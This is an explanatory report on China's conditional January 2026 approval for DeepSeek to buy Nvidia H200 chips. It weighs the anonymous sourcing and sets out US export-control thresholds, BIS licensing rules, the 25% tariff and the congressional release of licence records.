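# China's conditional approval for DeepSeek to buy Nvidia H200 chips (January 2026)

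## DeepSeek, the H200 and the two permissions a sale needs

On 30 January 2026 Reuters reported that China had given DeepSeek, a domestic AI start-up, approval to buy H200 chips from the American company Nvidia, on conditions that officials had yet to settle. The report, carried in The Standard's *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidias H200 chips*, cites two unnamed sources. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping H200s to China, and about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

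Selling an H200 to a buyer in mainland China legally requires permission from two governments. The US government must grant an export licence, which lets the seller ship a controlled chip to a named buyer. The Chinese authorities must give import approval, which lets the buyer purchase the chip and bring it into the country. The January report concerned only the Chinese approval.

### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023. High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded eight years earlier, paid for the company's research. Liang had begun buying Nvidia chips in bulk by 2021, before the US government restricted them. Outside investors put up about $7 billion in a funding round in May 2026.

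DeepSeek releases open-weight models, which means anyone can download the weights, the numbers produced by training, and run or modify the models on their own machines. It keeps the training data private. The company became famous for V3, released in December 2024, and R1, released in January 2025, which works through a problem at length before answering. Reuters describes DeepSeek's models as costing a fraction of what American rivals such as OpenAI spend, though DeepSeek's own figure for V3 covered only the computing time for the final training run, not the earlier research. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares lost about a sixth of their value as investors worried that AI companies might need far fewer chips than the market had assumed.

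Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) note in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that both models relied on the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the American export rules of the time. They suspect that the controls also pushed Chinese developers towards open models. Around major American policy moves, the number of copies developers made of a typical Chinese language-model project to build on rose by 0.143 a week, compared with 0.012 for American projects. The timing fits, but much else was happening in Chinese AI in those years, and the correlation can't isolate the effect of the controls.

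### What the chips do

Training builds a model from data, and inference runs the finished model for users. Both need compute, or calculating capacity, mostly to multiply large grids of numbers. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, performs huge numbers of these multiplications at once, which is why a chip first designed for video games became the standard hardware for AI. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how Nvidia's GPUs have developed since the mid-2000s. Three properties of a GPU matter most for AI work.

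A chip calculates faster with eight-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, so US regulators use a combined measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Nvidia lists the H200 at 3,958 trillion eight-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes that half the values in the data are zeros, which the chip can skip. Without that shortcut, the speed is 1,979 trillion, which multiplied by eight bits gives a TPP of 15,832.

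The size of a chip's memory limits how much of a model it can hold, and the memory's bandwidth limits how quickly the chip can read that data. Bandwidth matters most in inference, because a model that writes an answer piece by piece has to read through its weights again for every piece. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips has doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth have taken more than three years to double, so memory increasingly limits performance. Nvidia addressed this problem with the H200, which calculates at the same speed as the older H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80.

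The speed of the links between chips also matters. Large models don't fit on one chip, and companies train them on thousands at a time. The chips must constantly exchange results, and when the links are slow, expensive processors sit idle.

| Chip | Speed (TPP) | Memory size | Memory bandwidth | Links to other chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 (Nvidia, for China) | about 15,800 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
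| H20 (Nvidia, for China) | about 2,400 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H200 (Nvidia) | about 15,800 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| B300 (Nvidia, Blackwell generation) | about 56,000 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,800 GB/s |
| Ascend 950DT (Huawei) | about 8,000 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 2,000 GB/s |

The memory and link figures for the Nvidia chips come from the company's specifications. The H800's speed and memory come from Nvidia's datasheet for the H100, because the two chips differ only in their links and in high-precision arithmetic, which AI hardly uses. The speeds of the H20 and B300 are based on ratios that Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate. For the Ascend, the main Chinese alternative, the memory figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, and the speed and link figures come from the trade site Converge Digest.

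All of these figures are theoretical peaks, and they somewhat overstate the B300's lead. Its highest figure is for four-bit arithmetic, which suits inference. Training mostly uses numbers with more bits, and the B300's lead over the H200 is smaller there. The H20 has better memory than the H800 but about a seventh of the speed, which makes it decent for inference and poor for training.

Huawei's chip has half the H200's speed, about as much memory and faster links. A Chinese company could in principle match the H200's speed by buying twice as many, but Huawei can't make nearly enough of them. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's output was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2% in 2027. Most AI developers also already use Nvidia's software, which is another reason to prefer its chips.

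### The two permissions

Suppose DeepSeek wants 10,000 H200s. It places an order with Nvidia, or with a company that builds Nvidia's chips into servers. The seller then applies for an export licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. The application names the buyer and the intended use. BIS consults other departments, including Defense and State, before it decides. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

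A US licence to sell to one company does not cover sales to another. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, AsiaOne notes, including the internet groups Alibaba and Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, but none of those licences would let Nvidia ship chips to DeepSeek. A licence also does not oblige Nvidia to sell, the buyer to buy or China to let the chips in.

On the Chinese side, the buyer requests permission, and several bodies can block the purchase. In January, according to Reuters's sources, the industry and commerce ministries had approved DeepSeek's purchase, while the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's state planning body, was still deciding on the conditions. Customs officers then have to clear the shipment. Outsiders can seldom tell how far a request has got. Neither the ministries nor the NDRC answered Reuters's questions.

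In July 2026 Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they would be able to buy some H200s, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The article's machine-written summary adds that each company had to state how many chips it wanted and why. Officials were still deciding how many to allow, more than five months after the ministries had reportedly given DeepSeek conditional approval.

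The two permissions can also cover different numbers of chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes China's first approved deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland. Reuters reported that by November several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each.

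This is how 600,000 chips could pile up in Hong Kong, and why figures for H200 "sales to China" need careful reading. Even after Washington licenses a sale, the chips may never leave the seller, or may be shipped and never reach the customer. Kress told investors that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H200) to China in the quarter to 25 October, but that figure is Nvidia's revenue, and chips worth that much were not necessarily running in Chinese data centres.

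Del Sozzo and colleagues note that American export controls do not stop most users in a restricted country from renting computing time in a data centre elsewhere. A Chinese company that is refused permission to import chips can therefore sometimes still get computing power by running some of its work abroad.

### American chip controls, 2022 to 2025

The requirement for US permission dates from October 2022, when BIS first restricted exports of high-performance AI chips to China. BIS aimed to hold back Chinese military and commercial systems that depend on such chips. The rule covered only chips with both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links that could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second. The H100 and its predecessor, the A100, met both conditions.

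A chip was restricted only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to change only one. It made the H800, which kept the H100's processor but had slower links between chips. DeepSeek's chips therefore calculated as fast as the ones American companies were using but exchanged data less than half as fast, and its engineers put much of their effort into working around the slower links.

BIS closed the gap in October 2023. It dropped the link condition, so that speed alone could bring a chip under the controls, and the H800 became illegal to export to China without a licence. To stop companies from simply selling smaller chips in larger numbers, the bureau also began to count performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. Under the thresholds that Del Sozzo and colleagues set out, the controls cover

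- any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more;
- a chip with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800, if its density is at least 1.6;
- a chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more, if its density is at least 3.2.

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under these limits. Its TPP is about 2,370, just below 2,400. Dividing that by the Hopper processor's area of about 814 square millimetres gives a density of about 2.9, just below 3.2. The rules measured computing power and ignored most of what memory contributes, so Nvidia didn't have to cut back the memory. In 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that sits beside an AI processor, but these covered memory sold separately and didn't affect the H20.

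In April 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 also needed an export licence, and Nvidia had to write off billions of dollars of inventory. By August the government had reversed itself and agreed to license H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue. But Chinese officials questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it, so an American licence was no longer enough, months before the US began licensing H200s.

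In December 2025, after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, President Trump announced that he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25%. The Blackwell generation stayed off limits. The government collects its share as a tariff when the chips, made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, enter the United States on their way to China.

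Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate how much this changed. When the H20 was the best chip Nvidia could export, the B300 had 23.6 times the TPP of any chip a Chinese buyer could lawfully get. With the H200, the ratio falls to 3.54. The H200 also offers about twice as much TPP per dollar as the H20 did. The estimate assumes that the controls work and that no company outside their reach sells a comparable chip, and it leaves out memory.

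They note that the original 2022 rule would also have left a gap of 3.54. The two gaps match because the H800, which that rule allowed, has the same calculation speed as the H200, as the table of chips shows. The December decision therefore let Chinese buyers have the same calculation speed as before October 2023. It also allowed more than the 2022 rule had, since the H200 has more than twice the H800's link bandwidth and three-quarters more memory.

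Trump's announcement did not license any particular sale. In January 2026, BIS then issued a rule under which it would review H200 applications case by case, subject to security conditions.

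## What was reported on 30 January 2026, and how firm it was

BIS announced that rule on 13 January, in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). By then Chinese officials had begun telling companies not to buy the chip.

### From a purchase freeze to the first approvals

On 6 January, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters at a trade show in Las Vegas that he didn't expect Beijing to announce its permission. "It's just going to be purchase orders," he said, according to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO says purchase orders not formal declaration will signal Chinese approval*. He said any orders would mean that Chinese customers were able to place them. Two days later, Fortune's newsletter relayed a report that officials wanted companies to pause their orders (Nusca, 2026, *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia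 H200 orders*). But Bloomberg reported that China might approve imports before the end of March, according to an 8 January update to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions limits purchases to special cases* (2026).

Officials then took a harder line. On 13 January they summoned technology companies to meetings and told them not to buy H200s unless necessary. The same week, customs authorities told customs agents that the chips could not enter China. Reuters cited three people for the customs instruction and quoted one source who called the officials' wording "basically a ban for now" (*Chinas customs agents told Nvidias H200 chips are not permitted sources say*, The Standard). Officials gave no reasons and did not say whether this was a formal ban or a temporary measure. Reuters could not establish whether it covered existing orders. Beijing might have been protecting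 Chinese chipmakers, still working out its restrictions, or seeking leverage in talks with Washington.

The direction changed on 23 January, nine days after that report. Bloomberg Tax's *China Tells Alibaba, Tech Firms to Ready Nvidia H200 Orders* (2026) reported that regulators had given Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance approval in principle to prepare purchases, and that the companies could now discuss how many chips they would need. Huang arrived in Shanghai the same day for annual celebrations with Nvidia's staff in China.

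Reuters reported the first actual approvals on 28 January and updated the story as more people talked. In the early version, Business Recorder's *China gives green light to importing first batch of Nvidia’s H200 AI* (2026), two sources described an approval for several hundred thousand chips but declined to name the companies. A fuller version, TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026), cited three sources, named ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and gave a total of more than 400,000 chips. The conditions appeared only in a later version, The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidias H200*, in which four sources said Beijing was attaching conditions but had not yet decided what they were. A fifth person told Reuters that the licences were too restrictive and that customers weren't yet turning the approvals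 into purchase orders.

Reuters's sources had put the price at about $27,000 a chip, so 400,000 H200s would cost about $10.8 billion. Reuters had also reported that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million. Bloomberg had reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were each ready to order over 200,000, which together is roughly the total they were now to share with a third company.

The approvals don't necessarily contradict the customs instruction of two weeks earlier. The words "unless necessary" left room for exceptions, and officials may have decided that the largest internet companies qualified. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes roughly this policy. It says Chinese chips can't yet meet the needs of big AI model developers, while domestic suppliers are attracting smaller companies with lighter needs. DeepSeek has a small staff but would count as one of the model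 developers. Still, Reuters did not say on 28 January whether customs had withdrawn its instruction. While the instruction was in force, customs could still have turned back an approved company's shipment.

### The DeepSeek report

Two days later, Reuters reported that DeepSeek had also received conditional approval. Two people "familiar with the matter" said that the industry and commerce ministries had granted approvals to all four companies, with conditions that officials were still finalising. Only one said that the NDRC was deciding on those conditions. DeepSeek and the ministries did not answer requests for comment, and Nvidia did not respond about DeepSeek's approval, according to the text in The Standard. Only a few sentences of the short story concern the approval, and the rest is background, including the expected launch of DeepSeek's V4 model in mid-February and a US lawmaker's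 letter about Nvidia's earlier help to the company.

Reuters did not say how many chips DeepSeek could buy. The figure of more than 400,000 covers the other three companies, and it is unclear whether DeepSeek's chips would have been additional. Reuters also gave no date for the decision, cited no document and described none of the conditions. It did not report that DeepSeek had placed an order, or that any seller held an American export licence to supply DeepSeek.

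Readers also cannot tell who the two people were. "Familiar with the matter" could describe a ministry official, an employee of one of the buyers, someone at Nvidia or a distributor hoping for business. Each would have seen a different part of the process. An employee whose company had just had an encouraging call from a ministry might describe as an approval what an official would call a stage in the procedure. The two may also have been among the sources for the 28 January story, so the counts cannot be added together to give six or seven separate sources.

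### How good the evidence was

The evidence for the three internet companies is stronger than the evidence for DeepSeek. Bloomberg had reported approval in principle for them on 23 January. On 28 January the Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing had issued permits to several Nvidia customers, including Alibaba and ByteDance, according to Deutsche Welle's *黄仁勋对H200中国订单获批表示乐观* (德正, 2026). Only Reuters reported DeepSeek's approval. News outlets in several countries ran its story, including Aaj News in Pakistan, as *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2026), and an Australian newspaper, as *China conditionally allows DeepSeek to buy Nvidia chips*, by the Reuters reporter Fanny Potkin, but they all printed the same text, which relied on the same two people.

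Two later references can make these reports look firmer than they were, but neither is independent evidence of what the ministries decided. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2026), an entry in a database of trade measures, lists the permission for the three internet companies as "in force" from 28 January, although its heading includes the word "reportedly" and the date is the day the news came out. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* presents as fact the complaint that the licences were restrictive, which Reuters had from one anonymous person.

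Huang gave the strongest evidence against a firm approval. He flew from China to Taipei on 29 January, and reporters asked him about the Reuters story on the three internet companies. He called it "fake news" and said Nvidia had not received any orders, according to Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia H200 China sales await Beijing nod* (2026). "They are still deciding, and we are waiting patiently," he said of the Chinese authorities. He was better placed than most to know, because he had just visited customers, partners and government officials in China.

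Huang's "fake news" denial is weaker evidence against the story than it sounds. He based it on the lack of purchase orders, and Reuters's fifth source had already said that customers weren't placing them. The approvals were for the buyers, so Nvidia might not have heard of them until a customer tried to order. Huang also needed a favourable decision from Chinese officials and had little to gain by announcing one for them. He was speaking about other companies, the day before the DeepSeek story came out.

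Reuters's sources said that the ministries had approved the purchases but that the conditions were not yet settled. Huang said that the Chinese authorities were still deciding. Both could be describing the same unfinished process if the conditions could determine how many chips a company got, or whether it wanted them at all.

The word "licence" caused part of the confusion. In the DeepSeek story, Reuters reported that Huang believed China was still finalising the licence. His words are less clear in Business Recorder's *Nvidia’s CEO says China is still finalising license for H200* (2026), which quotes him as saying that "the actual license for H200 is being finalised" and then that he hoped "also the Chinese government" would allow sales. The "also" suggests that he may have been referring first to the American export licence and then to a separate Chinese decision. That would fit with Washington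 granting Nvidia a licence for small quantities of H200s in February. Deutsche Welle's article opens by reporting that Huang had said Beijing would allow the sales, but his quoted words express only a hope. His statement that the authorities were "still deciding" is much better evidence of Beijing's position than anything he said about a licence.

The Chinese government neither confirmed nor denied the approvals. On 29 January the news agency AFP asked the foreign ministry whether it could confirm them, and the spokesman Guo Jiakun referred the question to the "competent authorities" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 29, 2026*, 2026). He presumably meant the ministries that did not answer Reuters.

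Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, raised the doubt openly on 3 February in *Did Beijing just approve H200 imports for DeepSeek?* (2026). It had responded to the customs story with a similar headline, *Will China block H200 imports or not?* (2026). Both headlines are questions rather than findings, but the caution seems right. Each time, a few unnamed people described a decision that no authority would confirm, and within about two weeks the accounts went from a near-ban to approvals for hundreds of thousands of chips.

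On 24 February, David Peters, who oversees export enforcement at the US Commerce Department, told a congressional committee that Nvidia had yet to sell any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The lack of sales does not settle whether the January approvals were real, because the sales could have been waiting for American paperwork.

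In March, Reuters reported that Beijing had now cleared purchases by multiple unnamed companies. It also wrote that ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and DeepSeek had received "preliminary approval" in January, as reposted in LexisNexis' *Chinese authorities approve Nvidia’s H200 AI chip sales, source says*. Reuters still listed DeepSeek, which it might not have done if it had come to doubt its sources, but repeating a story doesn't add a second source. The word "preliminary" also makes clear that the January approval was not final, which the headlines at the time left vague. Huang had said that purchase orders would reveal Beijing's permission, and Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* (2026) reports that they had arrived by 17 March.

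In July, The Information reported that officials had told DeepSeek it would be able to buy some H200s. The report came from a different outlet and placed DeepSeek alongside Alibaba and ByteDance, which makes it more believable that DeepSeek was on the ministries' list in January. But it also suggests that the January approval was not final, since officials would hardly promise permission to a company that already had it.

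The ministries had probably cleared DeepSeek in some sense by 30 January, but DeepSeek probably could not have ordered chips that day and expected to receive them.

### The conditions under discussion

Of the several possible conditions that circulated in January, a requirement to buy Chinese chips as well attracted the most attention. Reuters reported on 28 January that the authorities had discussed tying each H200 purchase to a set ratio of domestic chips, and presented this as a past proposal. A few days earlier, the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao had reported that China would "encourage" buyers to take some domestic chips as a condition of approval, according to Chinascope, which summarises Chinese-language news in English. That wording seems inconsistent, since a company can ignore encouragement but not a condition.

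The first approvals came with a mandatory 70:30 ratio of Nvidia to domestic chips, according to *China greenlights initial Nvidia H200 orders under 70:30 purchase ratio* (2026) by MLex, a news service that covers regulation. If the ratio applied to the number of chips rather than the money spent, buyers of 400,000 H200s would also have had to buy about 171,000 Chinese chips. MLex published this on 29 January, and a day later Reuters's sources were still describing the conditions as unsettled, though officials might have fixed the ratio and left other terms open. Without a second source, the figure is best treated as a rumour.

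| Possible condition | Who reported it | Standing on 30 January |
|---|---|---|
| Buy H200s only when necessary | Reuters, in The Standard | An instruction to companies, according to several sources; no definition of "necessary" |
| Commercial use only, with no sales to the military, government agencies, state-owned companies or critical infrastructure | Bloomberg, in The Decoder | Expected on 8 January, before any approvals |
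| Special cases only, such as research with universities | The Information, in The Standard | Probably out of date once the large internet companies had approval |
| Buy some domestic chips, in no stated ratio | Reuters, in The Standard; Lianhe Zaobao, in Chinascope | Under discussion |
| Buy 30 domestic chips for every 70 from Nvidia | MLex | Rumour; one outlet, at odds with Reuters |

None of these reports describes terms set for DeepSeek. Because DeepSeek is a private company that sells AI services, it would probably have met a rule limiting the chips to commercial use. The effect of a quota requiring it to buy domestic chips as well is harder to guess. The quota would have added to DeepSeek's costs, because it would have had to pay for extra chips and find a use for them, but the added cost might have been close to nothing if it wanted Chinese chips anyway.

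The fifth source's complaint on 28 January that the terms were too restrictive suggests that customers already knew some of them, at least in draft. But the source may have meant the American conditions, which buyers could already read. Reuters did not say which government's licences the complaint was about.

### What "conditional approval" meant

"Conditional approval" can mean permission to go ahead within set limits, as when a homeowner has planning permission for a house of no more than two storeys. It can also mean agreement in principle, as when a bank has provisionally agreed to a mortgage. The borrower can't spend the money yet, because the bank still has to settle the amount and terms, and it may offer less than the borrower needs.

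The January report supports only the claim that the industry and commerce ministries had agreed in principle to let DeepSeek buy an unstated number of H200s, on conditions that the NDRC had not finished setting. Until it did, DeepSeek could not know how many chips it might buy or what it would have to do in return. Depending on the terms, the approval could have led to a large purchase, a token one or none.

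## Washington's export licences for the H200

Whatever terms the NDRC set, DeepSeek could not get H200s unless someone also obtained an American export licence to supply them. Two weeks before the Reuters story, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had set out its criteria for judging licence applications in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule that took effect on 15 January.

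Until then, BIS had applied a presumption of denial to advanced AI chips bound for China, so applicants had to persuade officials to approve a sale. BIS now reviews applications for some chips case by case, with no presumption either way, and it can still refuse a seller who meets every condition. It expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

### Which chips qualify

A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800, each about three-quarters of the limit. The B300, with a TPP of about 56,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000, exceeds both limits.

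BIS probably set the limits above the H200's specifications so that AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, could also sell a chip under the rule. BIS names AMD's MI325X as another chip that qualifies. Based on AMD's published specifications, it has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, just inside the limits.

A chip has to be below both limits, whereas in 2022 being below one of two was enough. BIS now limits memory bandwidth but not the links between chips, although the seller has to report their speed.

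The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Nvidia therefore can't do what it did twice before and design a new chip for China that falls just under the limits.

Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The presumption of denial still applies to chips shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to China, chips resold inside China, and chips for Chinese companies' data centres in other countries. If DeepSeek wanted to install H200s in Malaysia, for example, the seller would still face the presumption of denial.

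### What the seller has to promise

For each chip model, the computing power a seller ships to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States since the model's launch. BIS measures computing power in TPP, which is the same for every H200, so Nvidia may send China at most half as many H200s as it has shipped to US customers. This ceiling rises as its US sales grow. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, puts it at about 890,000 chips. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* cites an estimate from another think tank, the Center for a New American Security, that Nvidia may have sold around two million H200s in the United States, which would put the ceiling closer to one million.

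The seller must also show that the exports won't delay deliveries of any of its advanced chips to American customers. It may not make chips for China with factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for users in the United States.

Before a shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must test a sample of the chips. The lab must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no stake in the deal beyond its fee. It confirms that the chips' speed, memory and links are no better than the seller stated in the application. In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the tests as verifying "performance and security", but the rule only requires the lab to check performance.

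A seller can get a licence before doing any of this testing if it commits to filing the certificates before export. A licensed chip may therefore not be ready to ship, even if everyone involved wants the sale.

Much of the rule concerns checks on the customer. The seller must confirm that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence user, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. It must also obtain a description of the buyer's "know your customer" procedures for screening its own customers, and describe the physical security at the site. If other companies will use the chips remotely, the seller must give BIS a list of any based in China or seven other countries, including Russia and Iran.

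One licence condition could conflict with DeepSeek's practice of publishing its models' weights. Unless BIS agrees, a buyer that rents out computing power must not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to any user whom the seller did not disclose in the application. In its explanation of the rule, BIS treats training and running models for customers as a service of this kind, so the condition might well cover DeepSeek, which sells access to its models. Read literally, it would require DeepSeek to get the US government's permission before releasing the weights of a model trained on H200s. BIS may not read it that way, since it licensed sales to Alibaba, which has a large cloud business and also publishes open-weight models.

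These checks may not work well inside China, where the IAPS researchers think nobody can feasibly control who uses the chips or what for.

### How the government collects its 25%

The rule does not address the 25% share that Trump had promised the government. A legal briefing on JD Supra connects the fee he announced on 8 December with both the BIS rule and a new tariff under Section 232, a trade law provision that lets the president tax imports on national security grounds. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the rule.

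The two measures work together. Nvidia could normally send the chips straight from Taiwan to China, but BIS offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, and the lab must test the chips there. The chips therefore have to pass through American customs, where the tariff is charged. The government probably chose this indirect method because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

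A 25% tariff on an H200 priced at $27,000 would be $6,750 if customs officers valued the chip at its selling price. They might use a lower value, in which case the tariff would bring in less than 25% of what Nvidia charged for the chip.

### From the first licence to Kessler's testimony

In early February the Financial Times reported that the State Department, which also reviews H200 applications, was holding them up. The Commerce Department had finished its analysis, but State wanted tougher restrictions to make it harder for China to use the chips against American security interests. Reuters relayed the report in *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department* but could not immediately verify it.

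ByteDance's licence ran into a different obstacle that month. The US government was prepared to allow the sale, but Nvidia held up the licence over the terms for checking customers. ByteDance rents computing power to other companies, and Nvidia may have hesitated because the rule would have required it to certify facts about those companies that only ByteDance was in a position to know. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* had warned of the risks of such certifications.

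On 25 February, the day after David Peters told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, the company announced its first licence. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026), the licence covered a small number of chips, subject to inspection in the United States and the 25% duty. Nvidia still left China out of its forecast for data-centre sales because it did not know whether Beijing would let the chips in.

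By mid-May, Reuters had reported that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* names six of them: Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, the retailer JD.com, Lenovo and Foxconn. Lenovo and Foxconn build servers, so some of their chips may have been meant for other companies. DeepSeek is not among the six, but about four of the cleared companies are not named.

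Nvidia had not delivered any of the chips. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) attributes the delay to the export rules and Beijing's security concerns.

Shipments had begun by 14 July, when Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that "there have been minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He also called exports to the mainland and Hong Kong "trivial", according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Kessler had a reason to play down the numbers before a committee with many critics of the sales, but he ran the agency that issued the licences, and his account fits what Reuters had reported in May.

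Sales then picked up. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October would amount to about 89,000 chips if they were all H200s at $27,000 each. The number could be lower if the revenue included complete servers. Nvidia then stopped shipping, and Kress did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that the company again left sales of these chips to China out of its forecast.

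### The licence records

The number of chips BIS had licensed did not become public until 19 November, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee published information from the licence applications. Such applications are normally confidential, but Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act that allows Congress to release them if secrecy would harm the national interest. The committee's announcement, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), calls this the most detailed disclosure in the law's history.

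From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved 879,868. Both totals combine Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) gives the numbers for the four buyers that the committee singled out.

| Buyer | Chips BIS approved | Share of all approvals |
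|---|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All other buyers | 607,868 | 69.1% |
| Total | 879,868 | 100% |

Baidu is best known for its search engine and BYD for its electric cars. The last row before the total is the remainder after subtracting the four companies. If Reuters was right in May, it must include buyers such as ByteDance and JD.com.

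J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) gives more detail. The network is a local American site that automates its reporting, but its totals match the committee's. A BIS summary dated 11 May listed the approvals, which covered 21 applications. BIS had marked the licences "Approved, not shipped", which agrees with the May press reports and Kessler's testimony.

Nvidia had applied on 19 December to sell Tencent 445,000 H200s, almost three times as many as BIS eventually approved for the company and its subsidiaries. The approved total is twice the 75,000 that Reuters had given as the limit for each company, perhaps because the subsidiaries had their own licences. It also exceeds the limit of 100,000 that James gave for ByteDance and Tencent in August.

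### Did BIS look closely enough?

Officials approved about one chip in four. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, told CNBC this suggested that there was a process and that BIS wasn't approving everything it received, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

The ratio is weaker evidence of strictness than he suggests, because the rule's cap would have forced BIS to reject most of the requests. If the IAPS researchers are right, Nvidia could lawfully send at most 890,000 H200s, and the 3.4 million chips requested were nearly four times that. BIS approved close to 890,000 chips. That total includes AMD's chips, which have a separate ceiling, so Nvidia's approvals were further below its limit than the total suggests. Even so, BIS may have approved most of what the cap allowed.

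Critics in both parties focused on the buyers. All four companies in the table are on the Defense Department's Chinese military companies list, which names firms that it says work with China's military. Chris McGuire, a former US official, found it "astonishing" that listed companies accounted for more than 30% of the chips. He said this called into question whether Commerce had done "any serious national security review". Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, also thought BIS had approved licences "with little scrutiny".

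The 30% figure is correct for the share of approvals, but it doesn't measure the share of chips that reached China. Some buyers were added to the list only after BIS had approved their licences, as Inquisitr notes, so officials could not have found them there at the time. Being on the list does not by itself bar a company from buying chips. The rule excludes military users as export law defines them, and BIS could decide without contradiction that Tencent, whose business is mostly games, messaging and payments, was not one. Critics doubt that BIS examined the question carefully, and the numbers can't show whether it did.

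Mast also objected to two intermediaries, Maginfra and New Matrix, named in several of Nvidia's applications. He called them "fake companies" and suspected they were fronts for smuggling. The New York Times had reported in November that both had empty offices and links to companies under American sanctions. Neither answered CNBC's questions. The committee also raised concerns about a third firm, Aivres Systems.

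Mast discussed what it would mean "if" BIS had approved sales to the two firms, while the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* presents the approval as a fact. Either way, the committee found that every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion (a chip passing to a buyer or use outside the licence) as "low". If applications naming companies with empty offices also carried that rating, whoever filled them in probably did little checking.

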